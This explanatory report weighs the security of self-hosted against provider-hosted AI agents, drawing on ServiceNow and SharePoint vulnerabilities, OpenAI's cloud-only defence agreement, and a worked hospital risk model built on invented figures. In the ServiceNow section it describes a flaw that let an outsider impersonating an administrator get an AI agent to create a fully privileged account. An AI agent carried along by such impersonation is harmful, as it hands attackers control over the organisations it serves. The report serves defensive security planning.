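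The argument about insiders fits a company that rents machines and runs the agent itself, because its administrators keep all their access and the cloud company's staff gain some. It fits a provider-hosted agent less well, because the company's administrators lose most of their access to the runtime and the model, so the number of people who could tamper with the agent might rise or fall.

### ServiceNow's two groups of customers

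Companies use ServiceNow's platform, which includes AI agents, for IT support and other internal services. ServiceNow hosts the platform for some customers, while others run it themselves, so the same flaw can affect both groups.

In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow's software, CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider who knew an employee's email address impersonate that employee. If the employee was an administrator, the outsider could get an agent to create a new account with full privileges. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow updated most hosted instances itself, gave patches to self-hosted customers, and had no evidence of attacks before the fix.

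Hosted customers didn't always get updates automatically. *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists "hosted customers with unique configurations" among those who received an update separately. A self-hosted customer that waits 30 days to patch would have installed the fix on 29 November, about six weeks before the entry's date of 12 January 2026, so the delay probably did no harm in this case.

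The next case was worse for self-hosted customers. The security company Searchlight Cyber reported another flaw, CVE-2026-6875, to ServiceNow on 1 April 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026). In some circumstances, the flaw let an outsider run their own code on the platform without logging in. ThaiCERT dates the updates for self-hosted customers to 13 July. Spain's national cyber security institute, INCIBE, published its entry on the flaw, *CVE-2026-6875* (2026), the same day. ServiceNow had already updated its hosted instances when it announced the patches on 14 July, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*.

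*Attackers Exploit Critical ServiceNow RCE Flaw CVE-2026-6875* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers have targeted self-hosted instances since 17 July. A customer that patches after 30 days would have installed the fix on 12 August, after 26 days of exposure to known attacks. One that took two weeks would still have been exposed for about ten days. Hosted instances had no exposure after the announcement, if the update reached all of them.

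ServiceNow also handled at least two other flaws in 2026 by updating hosted instances itself and sending patches to everyone else. It knew of no attacks using either flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-0542 Detail* and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18885*. One of these four flaws is therefore known to have harmed customers who had to patch for themselves. All four come from one supplier, and the reports don't distinguish self-hosted customers with their own data centres from those who rent machines.

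### The SharePoint attacks

In July 2025, attackers broke into organisations' own servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The attacks did not affect SharePoint Online, the version that Microsoft hosts, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025).

This is weaker evidence about patching than it seems. Microsoft states that the flaws exist only in the on-premises product, so the online service wasn't protected by a faster fix. Quick patching wouldn't have been enough for on-premises customers either. That month's regular security update had only partly fixed the flaws, and Microsoft had no full patch when it first warned of the attacks, according to a copy of its notice in GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025). Customers had to rely on temporary protections until a full patch came out.

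SharePoint isn't an agent, but two of its risks also apply to on-premises agents. The on-premises version of a product can have flaws that the hosted version lacks, so an organisation can't assume it is installing the same software that the supplier runs. Attacks can also start before a patch exists, so fast patching alone isn't enough.

### When the provider fails

The flaw that AppOmni found also affected ServiceNow's provider-hosted agent product. ServiceNow had built the same secret into every customer's copy, so anyone who learned it could use it against all of them. Until the fix, hosted customers were as vulnerable as self-hosted ones, and a self-hosted copy behind a firewall was harder for an outsider to reach. ServiceNow had also given every customer a sample agent that could create records almost anywhere on the platform. It removed this agent after AppOmni's report.

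In a later case, attackers did get into hosted customers' data, querying tables that belonged to a subset of ServiceNow's customers. ServiceNow patched the flaw in its cloud platform on 5 June 2026, 59 days after it became known on 7 April, according to OffSeq's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers*. OffSeq is summarising other reports and doesn't make clear who knew about the flaw in April, so the 59 days may overstate how slowly ServiceNow reacted. The flaw was in the platform beneath the agents, not in an agent itself.

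Hosted customers had no patch to install during those 59 days. A customer that runs its own copy can at least disconnect that copy as soon as it hears of a flaw, but a hosted customer may not hear of the flaw until the provider has fixed it.

### OpenAI's case for keeping models in the cloud

An organisation that wants a particular model may not be able to run it on-premises. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War for classified work, but only through the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company wants to run and update its own classifiers, which check how people use the models, and to involve its security-cleared staff. This would let it verify for itself that the department isn't using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also refuses to install models on "edge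 devices", meaning hardware in the field, where they might control such weapons.

OpenAI is concerned about what the department might do with the model, which would be harder to see or stop if the model ran on the department's own servers. If the department broke the agreement, OpenAI could end the contract and switch off access to a hosted model, but a copy in the department's own building might keep running. OpenAI doesn't argue that its cloud is harder to hack than the department's servers.

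The same oversight could help a hospital whose administrator misused the agent, because someone outside the hospital might notice. But the provider's software, and perhaps its staff, would then examine questions about patients.

OpenAI claims that other AI companies have weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name the companies or give evidence in the announcement, and it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Providers disagree about whether to let customers run their models outside the providers' own data centres, since Google sells its Gemini models for air-gapped sites.

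### A hospital's decision

Suppose the hospital's agent can search patient records and draft letters, but a doctor has to send them. Only devices on the internal network can reach the agent. The hospital installs updates once a month, and five administrators have full access to the agent's machines. The hospital wants the arrangement that is less likely to lead to a serious breach of patient records.

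The hospital has no good data on most of this, so the figures here are invented to show how the decision works:

- The agent's software has six serious flaws a year. Each fix waits 15 days on average for the monthly update and another five for testing, so the agent is vulnerable for about 120 days a year.
- The chance that an intruder gets into the internal network and looks for the agent is 10% a year.
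- The chance that any one administrator deliberately steals records through the agent is 0.1% a year.
- If a provider ran the agent, the chance of a breach at the provider or in the hospital's connection to it would be 2% a year.

For the on-premises agent, the yearly chance of a breach is roughly:

10% × (120 ÷ 365) + 5 × 0.1% ≈ 3.3% + 0.5% = 3.8%

The provider's 2% is lower, so on these figures the hospital should choose the provider. The real gap could be wider, because an intruder who stays for several weeks has more chances to find the agent unpatched. The calculation also leaves out attacks that start before a fix exists, like those on SharePoint.

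The table changes one fact at a time.

| Change | On-premises | Provider-hosted | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 2% | Provider |
| The hospital installs urgent fixes within three days | 1.0% | 2% | On-premises |
| It separates the agent from the rest of the network, cutting the intruder's chance to 2% | 1.2% | 2% | On-premises |
| The chance of a breach at the provider is 5% | 3.8% | 5% | On-premises |
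| Only one administrator has full access | 3.4% | 2% | Provider |
| Outsiders can reach the agent from the internet, raising the intruder's chance to 50% | 17% | 2% | Provider |

Patching speed makes a large difference. The two arrangements are equally risky when the on-premises agent is vulnerable for about 55 days a year, or roughly nine days for each of the six flaws. If the hospital could install urgent fixes faster than that, the on-premises agent would be safer.

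The number of administrators matters much less than the speed of patching. Under monthly patching, the on-premises agent is riskier even with only one administrator. With three-day patching and five administrators, the provider would be less risky only if each administrator were more than three times as likely to steal records as the hospital assumed. The assumed 0.1% may well overstate the risk the agent adds, because some of the administrators can probably open patient records without it.

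The provider's 2% is the least certain figure, because the hospital can't inspect the provider's systems and has to rely on audits, contracts and past incidents. If the true figure were above 3.8%, the on-premises agent would be safer even with monthly patching.

Some facts would decide where to run the agent without a calculation. If the law or a contract barred the hospital from sending patient records to a provider, it would have to keep the agent on site or do without it. If doctors relied on the agent in emergencies, the hospital might want one that still worked when its internet connection failed.

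The calculation also counts every breach as equally bad, but the severity of a breach depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can cause before someone else has to make a decision. The worst this agent can do is disclose records, because a doctor has to send each letter. If it could change prescriptions by itself, the worst outcome would be harm to a patient. The hospital would then have to give more weight to the risk that an administrator edits the agent's instructions or that a provider changes the model without warning.

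### A local runtime with a remote model

The hospital could also run the agent's software on its own servers and send each prompt to a provider's model. It would get a stronger model than its own hardware could run, and it would have no inference server to patch. However, the agent could send the provider every record it looks up to answer a question.

The hospital's administrators would still have access to the runtime, and the hospital would still have to patch it. Moia and colleagues likewise advise designers of hybrid systems to consider threats to both parts.

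Suppose that two of the six flaws are in the inference server, which the provider now patches, and the chance of a breach at the provider falls to 1% because it no longer stores the agent's memory or credentials. With monthly patching, the hospital's total is:

10% × (80 ÷ 365) + 5 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 3.7%

That is almost the same as for the fully on-premises agent. If the hospital installed urgent fixes within three days, the total would fall to about 1.8%, slightly lower than for the provider-hosted agent but higher than for the fully on-premises one.

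The hospital could reduce the remaining risk by having the runtime remove names and other identifying details from each prompt before sending it. This would work better for a general question about a drug than for a letter about one patient's history, because the history may reveal who the patient is.
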